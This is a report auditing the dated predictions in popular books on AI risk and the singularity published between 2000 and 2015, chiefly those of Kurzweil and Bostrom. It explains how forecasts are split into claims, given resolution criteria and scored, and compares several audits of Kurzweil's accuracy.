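# Auditing the Dated Predictions in Popular Books on AI Risk and the Singularity, 2000–2015

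## The books and the kinds of prediction they made

The technological singularity is the idea that machines more intelligent than people will one day change the world faster and more deeply than anyone can now foresee. It goes back at least to the mathematician John von Neumann in the 1950s. Between 2000 and 2015, several authors wrote for general readers about this idea and the worry that such machines could be dangerous. Two prominent books were *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), by the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, and *Superintelligence* (2014), by Nick Bostrom, then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Both contain claims about what machines would be able to do and when they would match people. A dated claim names a year, a decade or a rate, so that someone can eventually find it true or false. As of late 2026, many of the dated claims in these books can be checked.

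### The two main books

As an inventor in the 1970s, Kurzweil concluded that most inventions fail because they reach the market at the wrong time, even when they work, so he began to model how fast processors, memory and communications were improving. He developed the models into a theory, the law of accelerating returns, which holds that information technologies grow exponentially and that the rate of growth itself rises, because a technology that becomes more cost-effective attracts more money to improve it. *The Singularity Is Near* applies the theory to computer chips, brain scanning, genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. In it, Kurzweil predicts that people will join their minds to their machines, and that by 2100 the nonbiological part of human intelligence will be "trillions of trillions of times more powerful" than an unaided brain.

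Bostrom writes about what would happen after someone builds a machine as capable as a person, and whether anyone could control it. He defines a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the best human minds in nearly every field. The opening chapter covers the history of artificial intelligence (AI), from a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College through two "AI winters", when funders lost patience with broken promises, to a table of the games in which programs had caught up with human champions. The rest is mostly argument, with little forecasting. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, credits him less with new ideas than with bringing the rigour of analytic philosophy to ideas from the margins of academic thought.

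### The rest of the shelf

The audit covers non-fiction books for general readers that were first published between 2000 and 2015 and deal mainly with the singularity or the danger of advanced AI. Six further books meet these criteria, and some contain much more checkable material than others.

Kurzweil's *How to Create a Mind* (2012) sets out a theory of how the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, recognises patterns, and argues that engineers can copy it. Hugo de Garis's *The Artilect War* (2005) predicts a war late in this century that kills billions, fought between people who want to build godlike machines and people determined to stop them. Nobody can check that prediction for decades. Hall's *Beyond AI* (2007) is more cheerful, and Kurzweil praised its optimism in a blurb. The blogger Peter (2007), in a review also titled *Beyond AI*, reports that the book's first two thirds survey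 the field and include some guesses about when and how AI will take off.

Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013) takes the alarmed side, with chapters on both the law of accelerating returns and the "intelligence explosion" (explained below). The publisher's description has AI matching and then passing human intelligence "in as little as a decade". This rules out almost nothing, since an AI that arrived in 2080 would be consistent with it. Stuart Armstrong's *Smarter Than Us* (2014) is a short introduction to why powerful AI would be hard to control. According to its publisher, Murray Shanahan's *The Technological Singularity* (2015) aims "not to make predictions" but to explore scenarios. In practice, Kurzweil supplies most of the dated claims and Bostrom most of the rest.

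Several well-known forecasts fall outside the rule. The roboticist Hans Moravec published *Mind Children* in 1988 and *Robot* in 1999. Damien Broderick's *The Spike* had a 2001 version but first came out in 1997. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the word "singularity", made his case in a magazine article, a novel and a 1993 conference paper, none of which is a popular non-fiction book. All eight books in the audit take the prospect of superhuman machines seriously, so the audit can compare Kurzweil with Bostrom but cannot show whether sceptics of the same years forecast any better.

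Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) was published a year too early to be included in the tally, but this report uses it to test scoring methods because it is the only one of these authors' books that outsiders have graded in bulk. *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) describes how volunteers graded 105 separate statements from the book, after an earlier round on the predictions for 2009. Luu, in *futurist predictions*, instead graded a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's forecasts and found 7 percent of them accurate, while Kurzweil claims 86 percent.

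### The basic concepts

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Small differences in this doubling time lead to large differences in growth. Over a decade, a quantity grows 32-fold if it doubles every two years and 1,024-fold if it doubles every year.

Kurzweil predicts the faster growth, and his claim covers more than chips. He relies most on price-performance, the computing speed a dollar buys, and expects it to keep rising whatever device does the computing. In his sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he calls Moore's law just one manifestation of the law of accelerating returns, which on his account held before transistors existed and will outlast them. A slowdown in chip-making would therefore count against Moore's law, but only the price-performance record can settle Kurzweil's thesis.

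Engineers usually measure a computer's speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOPS). One operation is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in a format similar to scientific notation. Kurzweil prefers "calculations per second" (cps), a looser unit that doesn't define what counts as one calculation, so comparing his figures with modern hardware requires choosing a conversion first.

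The books' predictions about machine capabilities rely on two standards, the Turing test and human-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In the Turing test, a judge holds a conversation and tries to tell a machine from a person. In the expert survey that Bostrom reports, HLMI means a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. HLMI is a much harder standard to meet, because a program might fool a judge for an hour and still be unable to do the work of a nurse or an electrician.

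The idea of an intelligence explosion predates both books; the mathematician I. J. Good described it in 1965. He argued that a machine that surpassed every human at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, since designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. That machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good added the condition that the first machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Kurzweil and Bostrom both quote the passage. Kurzweil treats the explosion as one part of a long acceleration already under way. Bostrom treats it as the main event, and thinks superintelligence is more likely to follow soon after HLMI than the surveyed experts did.

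"Singularity" has the least settled meaning of these words. Mathematicians use it for a point where a function such as *y* = 1/*x* grows past every finite limit, and physicists use it for the centre of a black hole. Kurzweil borrows it for a future period of change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly, though he says the growth rates stay finite. Vinge used it for the arrival of entities more intelligent than people. Bostrom writes that the term has been "used confusedly in many disparate senses" and avoids it.

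### How the two authors treat dates

Kurzweil thinks most forecasters go wrong by assuming that change will continue at its recent pace. The mistake is easy to make because an exponential curve looks straight over a short stretch. His best example is the human genome. In 1990, he writes, biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it, and many doubted that anyone could finish in fifteen years. At a constant pace the work would have taken ten thousand years, but if the yearly output doubles every year, it is done in the fourteenth. He concedes that people can also make the opposite error, as in the internet share bubble of 1997–2000, when investors expected growth even faster than the exponential trend.

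Using curves like this, Kurzweil predicts that computers will pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s and that the singularity will come in 2045. He calls it "a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability", as quoted in Wikipedia's *The Singularity Is Near*. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs how he gets to the second date. He expects a thousand dollars to buy about 10¹⁷ cps in the early 2030s. If the world spends a trillion dollars a year on computing by then, it will add at least 10²⁶ cps every year, which is his estimate for all living human brains combined. He does not call that the singularity because he thinks the effect on intelligence will not yet be profound enough. He puts the singularity in the mid-2040s, when he expects a thousand dollars to buy 10²⁶ cps and each year's new machines to have a billion times the capacity of all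 human brains.

The last step, from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ cps for the same money, is a billion-fold gain, or about thirty doublings in roughly thirteen years. That is one doubling every five months. If price-performance merely doubled every year, the gain over the same period would be about 8,000-fold. The 2045 date therefore depends on the second half of Kurzweil's law, which says that the rate of growth itself rises, and a reader who accepts only steady exponential growth has no reason to accept the date. AI Impacts raises other doubts. Kurzweil gives no clear reason why the threshold should be a billion times human capacity rather than parity. He counts the hardware produced each year when his comparison calls for all the hardware in use. He argues that the software will come quickly because knowledge of the brain is also growing exponentially, but he never compares the two rates.

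Bostrom says on the first page that his is "not a book about 'technological acceleration'". He says the case for taking machine intelligence seriously does not depend on extrapolating from past growth. He reports, without putting much weight on it, the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years in farming societies and every 6.3 years under industry, so that one more jump of similar size would bring the doubling time down to about two weeks.

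He is also suspicious of dated forecasts in general. He says that since the 1940s forecasters have tended to place human-level machines about twenty years ahead, with the expected date moving a year later every year. Two decades is near enough to hold attention and far enough off for unknown breakthroughs to happen, and it may be about as long as the forecaster's remaining career. Kurzweil's human-level date of 2029 was 24 years away when *The Singularity Is Near* came out, which fits the pattern, but he has not moved it, and he repeated both 2029 and 2045 in 2024. His dates for longevity have been less steady. Luu notes that in 2001 Kurzweil expected that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year, and that by 2016 he had postponed this to 2029.

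When Bostrom does make predictions, he states them as probabilities. He thinks the experts in the survey were too sure that HLMI would come this century, and puts the chance of its not arriving even by 2075 or 2100 above 10 percent. No single outcome can prove such a statement wrong. In his preface, quoted in the blog post *Highlighted passages from Bostrom's Superintelligence* (2016), he admits that "Many of the points made in this book are probably wrong" and says that every "might" and "probably" in the text is deliberate. These qualifications are honest, but a tally of only failed predictions would make his record look better because he made so few that could clearly fail.

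### Four kinds of claim

The dated claims sort into four kinds by what a checker would have to look at.

| Kind of claim | Example | Falls due |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Kurzweil: supercomputers will have the hardware to emulate human intelligence by the end of the decade | 2010 |
| Capabilities | Bostrom: at their current rate of improvement, Go programs might beat the human world champion in about a decade | about 2024 |
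| Technical route | Kurzweil: within two decades scientists will understand in detail how every region of the brain works | 2025 |
| Arrival dates | Kurzweil: the singularity | 2045 |

Claims about computing power can be hard to settle, even though people have recorded the speed and price of machines for decades. In the table's example, the speed of the top supercomputer in 2010 is easy to look up, but whether it was enough "to emulate human intelligence" depends on an estimate of how much computing the brain does, and published estimates differ by many powers of ten.

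A capability claim predicts an event, such as a program winning a match or passing a test, and the terms of the contest make it hard to check. Bostrom's Go forecast also depends on programs continuing to gain about one rank a year. If they had improved much faster and won early, one could fairly ask whether the forecast had succeeded or its premise had failed.

Some predictions concern the technical route to intelligent machines. Kurzweil expects to get there mostly by reverse engineering the brain, which means scanning it in increasing detail, working out its principles and writing them into software. A more literal version is whole brain emulation, which runs a scanned human brain as a computer program. Checking these predictions tests the reasoning behind a forecast, and they can fail even if the forecast comes true. Kurzweil would be right about the year but wrong about the route if a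 computer passed the Turing test in 2029 before anyone had worked out how the brain's regions function.

Most readers remember the arrival dates predicted for HLMI, superintelligence or the singularity, and most of those dates have not yet come. Kurzweil's Turing test prediction belongs to two kinds. Passing the test counts as a capability, because a judge can observe it. His view that a pass would show "intelligence indistinguishable from that of biological humans" belongs with the arrival dates.

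Some of Kurzweil's dated claims fit none of the four kinds. In 2005, for instance, he wrote that drugs letting people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight would be available in five to ten years. The tally excludes claims like this about medicine and longevity.

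## Turning a book into a list of claims that can be scored

Kurzweil and Bostrom made their forecasts in running prose, so a scorer must first split the text into separate claims. How the scorer splits it can change the result. The chapter on 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) has 63 paragraphs of predictions. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, counts 147 predictions in it, and the volunteers who later graded the chapter worked from a list of 172.

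The audit builds its list in five steps:

1. Copy the author's words, with the page number.
2. Find the date and any condition.
3. Split compound sentences.
4. Write the resolution criterion, the test that decides whether the claim came true.
5. Mark claims that depend on one another.

Each claim then gets one of six verdicts: early, on time, late, missed, not yet due or not scorable. A claim is late if the event happened after the predicted date, and missed if it still has not happened. Ideally, the person making the list would finish all five steps before looking up any outcomes. But anyone auditing books this old already knows roughly how phones and cars developed, so each choice needs a written reason that another reader can dispute.

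### Copying the words

A paraphrase is shorter than a quotation and easier to grade, but it tends to lose the qualifiers. Kurzweil complains about a critic who marked as false his prediction that most portable computers would have no keyboards. He points out that the full passage is about devices that make phone calls, monitor the body and give directions, and that most such devices had no alphanumeric keyboard in 2009. Readers may still think he is stretching the word "computer", but they need the original passage to argue the point.

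Someone also has to decide which passages to copy. Kurzweil's own review of *The Singularity Is Near* grades ten predictions, all from one passage in chapter 6, and then updates the book's graphs. For *The Singularity is Near: How Kurzweil's Predictions Are Faring* (2017), the web developer Paul Feakins went through the whole book and scored 25 claims from pages 11 to 473. One, on page 105, was that by the end of the decade visiting a website would mean entering a virtual-reality environment. Another, on page 424, was that dust-sized devices would be able to carry out reconnaissance missions before the decade was over. Feakins marks both false, and Kurzweil's review includes neither. Reading the whole book is slow, but it keeps the choice of pages from influencing the score.

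### Dates and conditions

A prediction's date often appears outside the sentence that states it. For example, Kurzweil's forecast about displays in eyeglasses gets its date from the heading "The 2010 Scenario" and an earlier sentence about computers arriving at the beginning of the next decade.

Even a clear date can mean that exact year or a longer period around it. Kurzweil argues for the longer period. His 1999 book describes 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, and his 2005 book jumps from 2010 to 2030, so he says the dates were meant to give a sense of life around those times. He would therefore count a prediction for 2010 that comes true in 2012 or 2013 as "essentially correct". He adds that his critics thought what he predicted was decades or centuries away, or would never happen.

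There is still a good case for holding Kurzweil to the year he gave. In *The Future of Intelligent Technology and Its Impact on Disabilities* (2003), he wrote "By 2010, computers will disappear", which sounds like a deadline. Many of the products he described were widely expected, so the timing was the hard part of the forecast. A few years can also be a large error. If a quantity doubles every year, a forecast that comes true three years late was eight times the actual value on its due date.

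The audit sets each deadline at the last day the author's words allow, so "by 2010" expires on 31 December 2010. If the event happened in 2012, the verdict is "late", which records the delay without treating the forecast as worthless. Feakins faces the same problem of interpreting a deadline with "By the 2020s", which could mean before 2020 or any time up to the end of 2029. Under the audit's rule, the deadline is the end of 2029.

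Some claims, like Bostrom's forecast about Go, apply only if a stated condition holds. The auditor writes a separate test for the condition and checks it first. The rest of the claim is scored only if the condition held; otherwise the claim is unscorable and does not count as a miss. This is fair to authors who told readers where a forecast might break down, but it could also let any author excuse a failed forecast by adding a condition later. The auditor therefore accepts only conditions stated in the book alongside the claim.

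A premise the author asserts as fact does not count as a condition. Kurzweil says the graphs in *The Singularity Is Near* are "themselves predictions" that the trends will continue. If one of those trends stops, that doesn't excuse any failed claims he based on it.

Claims with no date go into a separate list. On page 336 of the 2005 book, Kurzweil writes that "we will ultimately move toward a decentralized educational system". Feakins scores this as true, citing online courses. But "ultimately" sets no deadline, so the claim could never have been scored false and shouldn't count as a success. Without it, Feakins's tally falls from 9 true out of 25 to 8 out of 24. The audit does not count undated claims as misses either, so an author can avoid bad marks by leaving out dates. The separate list is worth keeping because it shows how much of a book's forecasting nobody can check.

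### Splitting compound sentences

In the 1999 book, Kurzweil wrote of 2009: "Intelligent roads are in use, primarily for long-distance travel." Once a car had locked onto the highway's control sensors, its driver could "sit back and relax". He added that local roads would still be "predominantly conventional".

Here are two criteria for the passage, with their verdicts:

- **Intelligent roads.** By 31 December 2009, ordinary drivers in the United States can use at least one public long-distance highway whose sensors guide the car. *Missed.*
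- **Local roads.** On that date, most local roads in the United States have no such sensors. *On time.*

The volunteers' list split the passage into two statements, which gave Kurzweil one success and one failure, or 50 percent. In his own review, Kurzweil kept the passage whole and marked it "Wrong (about ten years off)", which is 0 percent. His "ten years" is generous. As evidence, he cites the driverless-car contests run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and Google's self-driving cars, which had covered 140,000 miles. But those cars carry their own sensors and drive on ordinary roads, and the intelligent roads in his prediction have still not arrived.

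One reason to score the two claims separately is that Kurzweil asserted both, and either could have been false without the other. If sensors had spread to every suburban street by 2009, he would have been wrong about local roads. A reason against is that the sentence about local roads mainly limits the bold claim before it. Almost anyone could have predicted in 1999 that most local roads would stay as they were. If the claims were scored separately, an author who attached a safe statement like this to every bold one would score at least 50 percent.

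Scoring a compound prediction as a single claim is unfair to authors who give details. If a sentence contains five independent details and the author has an 80 percent chance of getting each one right, the chance of getting all five right is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, so a good forecaster would look like a poor one. Kurzweil's 1999 prediction that cables would be disappearing by 2009 covers pointing devices, microphones, displays, printers and the occasional keyboard. He marks the whole prediction correct, although most desktop displays in 2009 still had cables.

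The audit splits a sentence into separate claims when each part could come true without the others and a well-informed reader at the time might have doubted each one. It keeps a qualifier with the claim it limits. Under these rules, the prediction about cables becomes several claims, and the passage about roads remains a single claim, with the verdict "missed".

Some trivial claims are predictions in their own right. Kurzweil's list of correct predictions includes one that government agencies would "continue to have the right to gain access to people's files" and another that the United States would continue to be the economic leader. The audit marks a claim as trivial and leaves it out of the tally if a forecaster who assumed that nothing would change would have got it right. Leaving out whatever looks obvious would be risky, because most things look obvious afterwards.

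That test settles most cases, but not Kurzweil's prediction that China would have "emerged as a powerful economic player", which he says was not so clear in the 1990s. China was already the world's seventh-largest economy in 1999, though its growth could have stalled as Japan's had. A no-change forecaster would have been right only if seventh place counts as powerful. If Kurzweil had predicted that China would reach second place, as it did, the claim would clearly not be trivial.

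### Writing the resolution criterion

The eyeglass forecast shows how much a score can depend on how a forecast is turned into a claim. "Displays will be built into our eyeglasses and contact lenses," Kurzweil wrote on page 312 of *The Singularity Is Near*, "and images projected directly onto our retinas." In 2010 he admitted that the wording doesn't make clear whether the technology would merely exist or be common or ubiquitous. He marked the prediction "essentially correct".

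"Will be" could mean that at least one such product exists, that many people use it, or that nearly everyone does. The third reading is too strict because the sentence doesn't include "all" or "always". The audit has to choose between the other two and score eyeglasses and contact lenses separately, because either could arrive without the other.

| Reading | Criterion, to be met by 31 December 2010 | Eyeglasses | Contact lenses |
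|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | At least one model that projects images onto the retina is on sale or in regular service | On time | Missed |
| Common use | At least one American adult in ten uses such a device | Missed | Missed |

If the prediction requires only that the devices exist, Kurzweil has good evidence for eyeglasses. The American company Microvision had made wearable retinal displays, and several military units had used them for several years. His discussion of the 2005 prediction does not mention contact lenses. The nearest thing to one was a laboratory device. An MIT Alumni Association article (2010) quotes a commenter who defended Kurzweil by noting that the University of Washington had announced a contact lens with a built-in LED display. That lens might also count if the criterion accepted laboratory prototypes, so the criterion has to define "exists."

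The forecast fails if it means that such displays would be in common use. Kurzweil conceded in 2010 that they were not yet, and expected them to be within a couple of years. In 2017 Feakins was still asking where they were, and they have not become common since. The forecast fails even with a 2013 deadline, so the dispute over years and decades does not affect this result.

The existence reading takes the words literally, since Kurzweil's 1999 version said only that displays built into eyeglasses "are also used". But he also says that his 2010 predictions were meant to show what life would be like around that time, and a display worn by a few soldiers shows little about that. Kurzweil (2006) described the same technology as something for everybody, writing that images would come from your eyeglasses early in the next decade, "so you won't have to carry around displays". The existence reading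 also makes the forecast close to trivial. If military units had been using these displays for several years by 2010, the claim may already have been true when the book came out.

The audit therefore reads the sentence according to common usage and scores it "missed". When an author's statements about what he meant conflict, the audit gives more weight to those he made before the predicted date, because afterwards he could see which meaning would suit him better.

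Other words in the criterion need the same care. In 1999, Kurzweil predicted that at least half of all transactions would be online. He later counted this as correct, relying heavily on currency trading, which is worth trillions of dollars a day. Counting only purchases by ordinary shoppers would have changed the result. He also counted personal computers as "commonly embedded in clothing," partly because people carried phones and music players in their pockets. He is right that graders shouldn't impose today's product categories on an old forecast, and an iPod is a computer in the sense he intended. But "embedded" is harder to defend, because a phone in a pocket isn't part of the clothing.

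### Claims that depend on one another

Under business and economics, Kurzweil grades five consecutive predictions about buying media. He predicted that most purchases would involve no physical object, and that people would browse virtual malls and download what they chose. They would be able to buy permanent access or rent it, and sellers would be able to restrict access to one person or a group. He marks four correct and one essentially correct. All five depend on sales of music, films and books moving online, so they were likely to succeed or fail together.

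The same thing happens on a larger scale with claims based on one curve. A book could make a hundred predictions about what computers will do that all come true if price-performance keeps doubling on schedule and all fail if it doesn't. A score of 100 out of 100 would then show only that the curve held, which amounts to one successful prediction.

Statistics gives a way to measure the loss. Suppose there are *n* claims and the correlation between any two of them is *ρ*, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always stand or fall together. The hundred claims then carry about as much information as a smaller number of independent ones:

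effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

With *n* = 100, the effective number of independent predictions is about 1.1 if *ρ* is 0.9, about 2 if *ρ* is 0.5, and about 9 even if *ρ* is only 0.1. Nobody can measure *ρ* precisely for a book's predictions, but even a modest correlation makes a long list much less impressive.

The audit groups claims that rest on the same measured quantity or event, so that the tally can count each group once. It does not group claims merely because they share a theory. Kurzweil derives nearly all his forecasts from the law of accelerating returns, and putting them all in one group would reduce the audit to a single yes or no, even though their outcomes have differed. In the mid-2000s, for example, the speed of a single processor core stopped rising at its old rate, while the total speed of supercomputers kept growing.

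### Safeguards for the grading

The volunteers who graded the 1999 book knew whose predictions they were judging, so their opinions of Kurzweil may have affected their marks. Removing the author's name and mixing the claims with statements from other forecasters would reduce this risk, but only partly, since graders can recognise a famous prediction or look it up. At least two people should grade each claim, because their disagreements show which criteria are still vague.

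Blinding graders does not correct for gaps in their knowledge of what happened. Kurzweil says some critics mark his predictions false because they do not know what is already on the market, and a grader who had never heard of Microvision might well think no retinal display existed in 2010. The remedy is to give every grader the same file of outcome evidence, compiled by someone who does not grade.

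Sign-flipped control statements test whether graders tend to agree with whatever they read. Half the graders see a prediction such as "Retinal displays will be common by 2010", and the other half see its opposite, "Retinal displays will not be common by 2010". If everyone judged consistently, the two shares of agreement would add up to no more than 100 percent. If 60 percent agree with the prediction and 55 percent agree with its opposite, the total is 115 percent, so at least 15 points of the agreement come from vague wording or a habit of saying yes.

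## Choosing a scoring rule: why audits of Kurzweil disagree

Kurzweil gave himself 86 percent for the predictions about 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Nine volunteers who graded the same chapter put him at 42 percent. Luu, working from a Wikipedia list that overlaps with the chapter, put him at 7 percent. The gap between Luu and the volunteers nearly closes when their figures are calculated on the same basis, but the gap between Kurzweil and everyone else remains.

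### The audits

In his October 2010 review, Kurzweil grades 147 predictions individually and argues for each grade. He marks 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. "Essentially correct" means he expected the prediction to come true within the next year or two. The 86 percent figure counts both the entirely correct and the "essentially correct" predictions.

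In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven of the predictions for 2009 that seemed to have failed. Kurzweil answered with a tally of 108 predictions from the book, of which he counted 89 as entirely correct and 13 as essentially correct, for a score of 94 percent. John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, describes the exchange in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010). Kurzweil's October tally of the same book included 39 more predictions, and his score was eight points lower.

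Stuart Armstrong, whose *Smarter Than Us* is one of the eight books covered here, did the first large outside audit. He first graded ten randomly chosen predictions himself. He judged five true to some extent and four false to some extent, and he couldn't classify the last. He did not want to rely on a single grader, so he recruited volunteers, as he recounts in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). The volunteers got 172 statements in random order and marked each one true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false.

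*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) gives the full breakdown of the nine volunteers' 531 judgements: 27 percent true, 15 percent weakly true, 14 percent weakly false, 32 percent false and 11 percent undecided. One volunteer graded all 172 statements, so the other eight averaged about 45 each, and a typical statement had only three graders. The standard for timing was fairly lenient, since a prediction passed if it was true by 2011. The standard for substance was stricter, because graders had to ask whether a prediction would have been useful to someone in 1999 planning for the future, which is a harder test than whether it sounds impressive in hindsight.

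A separate group on Youtopia, a site where volunteers earned points for tasks, graded the list much more harshly. Armstrong and colleagues give that result less weight because the grading was not blinded or randomised.

In 2020 Armstrong ran the exercise again, on the same book's predictions for 2019. 34 people made 3,078 judgements on 105 statements, and 24 of them worked through the whole list. They rated about half of the statements plainly false. Every grader chose "false" on five statements, all about virtual reality or artificial touch. The best-rated statement was that the human underclass would still be an issue.

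Luu chose the Wikipedia list because Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had linked to it in an article repeating the 86 percent figure. Of the 59 predictions on the list that Luu could rate, 4 had come true. Including some arguable cases raises the score to 7 out of 62, or 11 percent.

| Audit | Statements | Graders | Right, at least in part | Wrong, at least in part |
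|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 | Kurzweil | 94% | 6% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147, for 2009 | Kurzweil | 86% | 14% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2013 | 172, for 2009 | 9 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers, 2013 | 172, for 2009 | not stated | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2020 | 105, for 2019 | 34 | about 24% | about two thirds |
| Luu | 59, mostly for 2009 and 2019 | Luu | 7% | 93% |

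Kurzweil's "partly correct" predictions are in the right-hand column, because he does not count them towards his own headline figure.

### Where the points go

How an audit counts half-right answers makes a large difference to the score. In 2013, volunteers made 531 judgements of Kurzweil's predictions. Counting only those marked "true" gives him a score of 27 percent. Adding those marked "weakly true" gives the published 42 percent. Also dropping the 58 undecided judgements from the total, which is reasonable too, gives 48 percent.

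Luu also objects that the 2020 audit's figure of about 12 percent "true" is a share of individual grades, not of predictions. If one grader in eight marked every statement true and the other seven marked every statement false, about 12 percent of the grades would be "true" even though most graders had rejected every statement. Luu instead averaged the grades for each statement, on the scale from 1 for true to 5 for false, and found that only 3 of the 105 averages round to "true".

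That is right about the pooled figure, but averaging is too harsh in a different way. Nobody can give a grade better than 1, so a few dissenters pull the average away from that end of the scale. If 29 of 34 graders said "true" and 5 said "false", the average would be 1.59, which rounds to "weakly true". The same happens at the "false" end, where only 32 statements, or 30 percent, averaged 4.5 or worse, although half of the judgements were "false". Using each statement's median grade would avoid both problems.

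The choice of list matters too, because well over half of the items on the Wikipedia list are about 2019, the year for which every audit scored Kurzweil poorly. Luu also read the predictions strictly and gave no credit for near misses. Luu's 7 percent is therefore best compared with the share of plain "true" verdicts in the 2020 audit, which is 12 percent with pooled judgements and 3 percent with averaged ones. Compared this way, the two audits hardly disagree.

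The Wikipedia list omits Kurzweil's successful forecast that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, as well as his failed forecasts about life expectancy. It also paraphrases his predictions. Kurzweil wrote that computers with high-resolution displays would come in a range of sizes, the smallest like a ring or a pin and the largest like a thin book. The list changed this to people using computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books, and Luu marked it wrong because only the books had arrived. Luu set aside several claims about computing power as undefined and left a few others unrated, saying that the overall score was so low that one more answer would not matter. A grader shouldn't skip claims for that reason, because doing so assumes the result.

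The time allowance can't account for much of the remaining 44-point gap between Kurzweil and the 2013 volunteers, since both sides allowed a year or two. Readers who discussed the results online suggested that graders may not know how far the latest technology has spread, while Kurzweil may think it has spread further than it has. One of them proposed showing graders Kurzweil's argument for each prediction and seeing how many changed their minds. This would be easy to do, but I expect only a modest shift, because many of his arguments depend on what a word means. For example, he predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies, joined in a network. He counts a phone, a camera, a music player, a headset, a laptop and a printer, and adds that chips with several cores will soon put two, four or eight computers in each device. A grader could accept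 all these facts and still mark the prediction false by using a narrower definition of "computer".

### One prediction under six rules

In 1999 Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would commonly use translating telephones to talk to speakers of other languages. By his own account, nobody could buy one in June 2009. Jibbigo, an app that translated speech between Spanish and English, went on sale for the iPhone that October, and its Japanese version later topped the app chart in Japan. Kurzweil defended the prediction by arguing that he had said "commonly used", not ubiquitous.

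| Rule | Evidence that decides it | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| It exists by the end of 2009 | Jibbigo, October 2009 | Right |
| Kurzweil's: true now, or within a year or two | Popular apps by 2010 | Right |
| The volunteers': true by 2011 and useful to a planner in 1999 | Apps on sale, little everyday use | Arguable |
| Luu's: true as written, on the date | Translation in 2010 "basically hopeless" | Wrong |
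| Ten years' grace | Routine use in conversation by 2019 | Right |
| Common use by the end of 2009, with later arrival recorded | Not common in 2009, routine by 2019 | Late |

The evidence for 2019 comes partly from Luu, who accepted the claim that people routinely used translation machines in conversation by then, but remarked that it was not very informative. A reader who returned to *Assessing Kurzweil* in 2020 also thought that translation apps had entered ordinary conversation only in the previous few years.

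The "arguable" in the table comes from the instruction about planners. Someone who heard the forecast in 1999 and built a business for a mass market in 2009 would have run out of money waiting. IEEE Spectrum uses this example against Kurzweil. It is a fair one because he says he took up forecasting to time his inventions.

### Kurzweil's two replies

Kurzweil says that his critics pick out the misses. He cites one who listed five "false" predictions and three accurate ones and ignored the rest of the 147. This is a sound complaint about that critic, and about Anissimov's list of seven, because a list chosen for its failures can't give a success rate. But the volunteers were given the whole chapter's predictions in random order and still found about half as many successes as he did, so selection can't explain their disagreement with him.

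Kurzweil's other reply, that his dates stand for decades, makes little difference by his own figures. The late predictions are the 12 he calls essentially correct, and without them he would still count 78 percent of his predictions as correct. The volunteers also set their deadline at 2011, which allowed nearly all the extra time he allows himself.

The share of judgements on the false side rose from 46 percent for Kurzweil's 2009 predictions to about two thirds for his 2019 predictions, which were audited in 2020. If his dates were simply off by a few years either way, the two shares should have been about the same. The comparison is rough, because different people graded the two lists and the 2019 predictions are bolder, but it suggests that his errors grow with the distance of the forecast.

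### Do his predictions come true ten years late?

Some readers think Kurzweil is right about what will happen but about a decade early. Others suggest that things take twice as long as he expects. Both views put the events he predicted for 2009 in about 2019, because he was writing ten years ahead, but they imply different dates for his later predictions.

| Kurzweil's date | Date of the book | If he is ten years early | If he expects double the real speed |
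|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 1999 | 2019 | 2019 |
| 2019 | 1999 | 2029 | 2039 |
| 2029 | 1999 | 2039 | 2059 |
| 2045 | 2005 | 2055 | 2085 |

Regrading the predictions for 2009 therefore can't distinguish the constant delay from the double speed, however well those predictions now score. Regrading the predictions for 2019 can, but not before 2029. One reader of the 2020 results gave the constant delay a 15 percent probability and the double speed 25 percent. Armstrong expected neither and thought some predictions would come true late and others never.

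A rising score would be weak evidence that Kurzweil's predictions are coming true ten years late. Most of them, once true, stay true, so nearly any list of hoped-for inventions will look better as the years pass. To confirm a ten-year delay, a grader would have to record the year each prediction first met its criterion and find that the delays cluster around ten years, with few predictions still unfulfilled. The limited evidence suggests that delays differ by field. The reader who returned to the predictions in 2020 noticed that Kurzweil had done much better on software, such as speech recognition, than on hardware and biology. Kurzweil had expected computers made of carbon nanotubes by 2019, but silicon still had no serious competitor.

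A prediction can also come true only slightly late, but for reasons its author did not have in mind. Kurzweil expected most meetings and most contact between teachers and students to happen remotely by 2019. Both predictions briefly came true in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

Longevity fits worst with the theory that Kurzweil's predictions are consistently ten years early. If they were, the gains in life expectancy that he first expected by 2011 would have come by 2021, but they did not. He had already moved the date to 2029, and in July 2026 Eitan Gefen (2026) reported in Hebrew on the Israeli news site ynet that Kurzweil now expects victory over ageing in 2032. The wording has also changed, so these may not be exactly the same prediction, but a forecaster who was consistently ten years early would not have had to move the date twice.

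### The missing baseline

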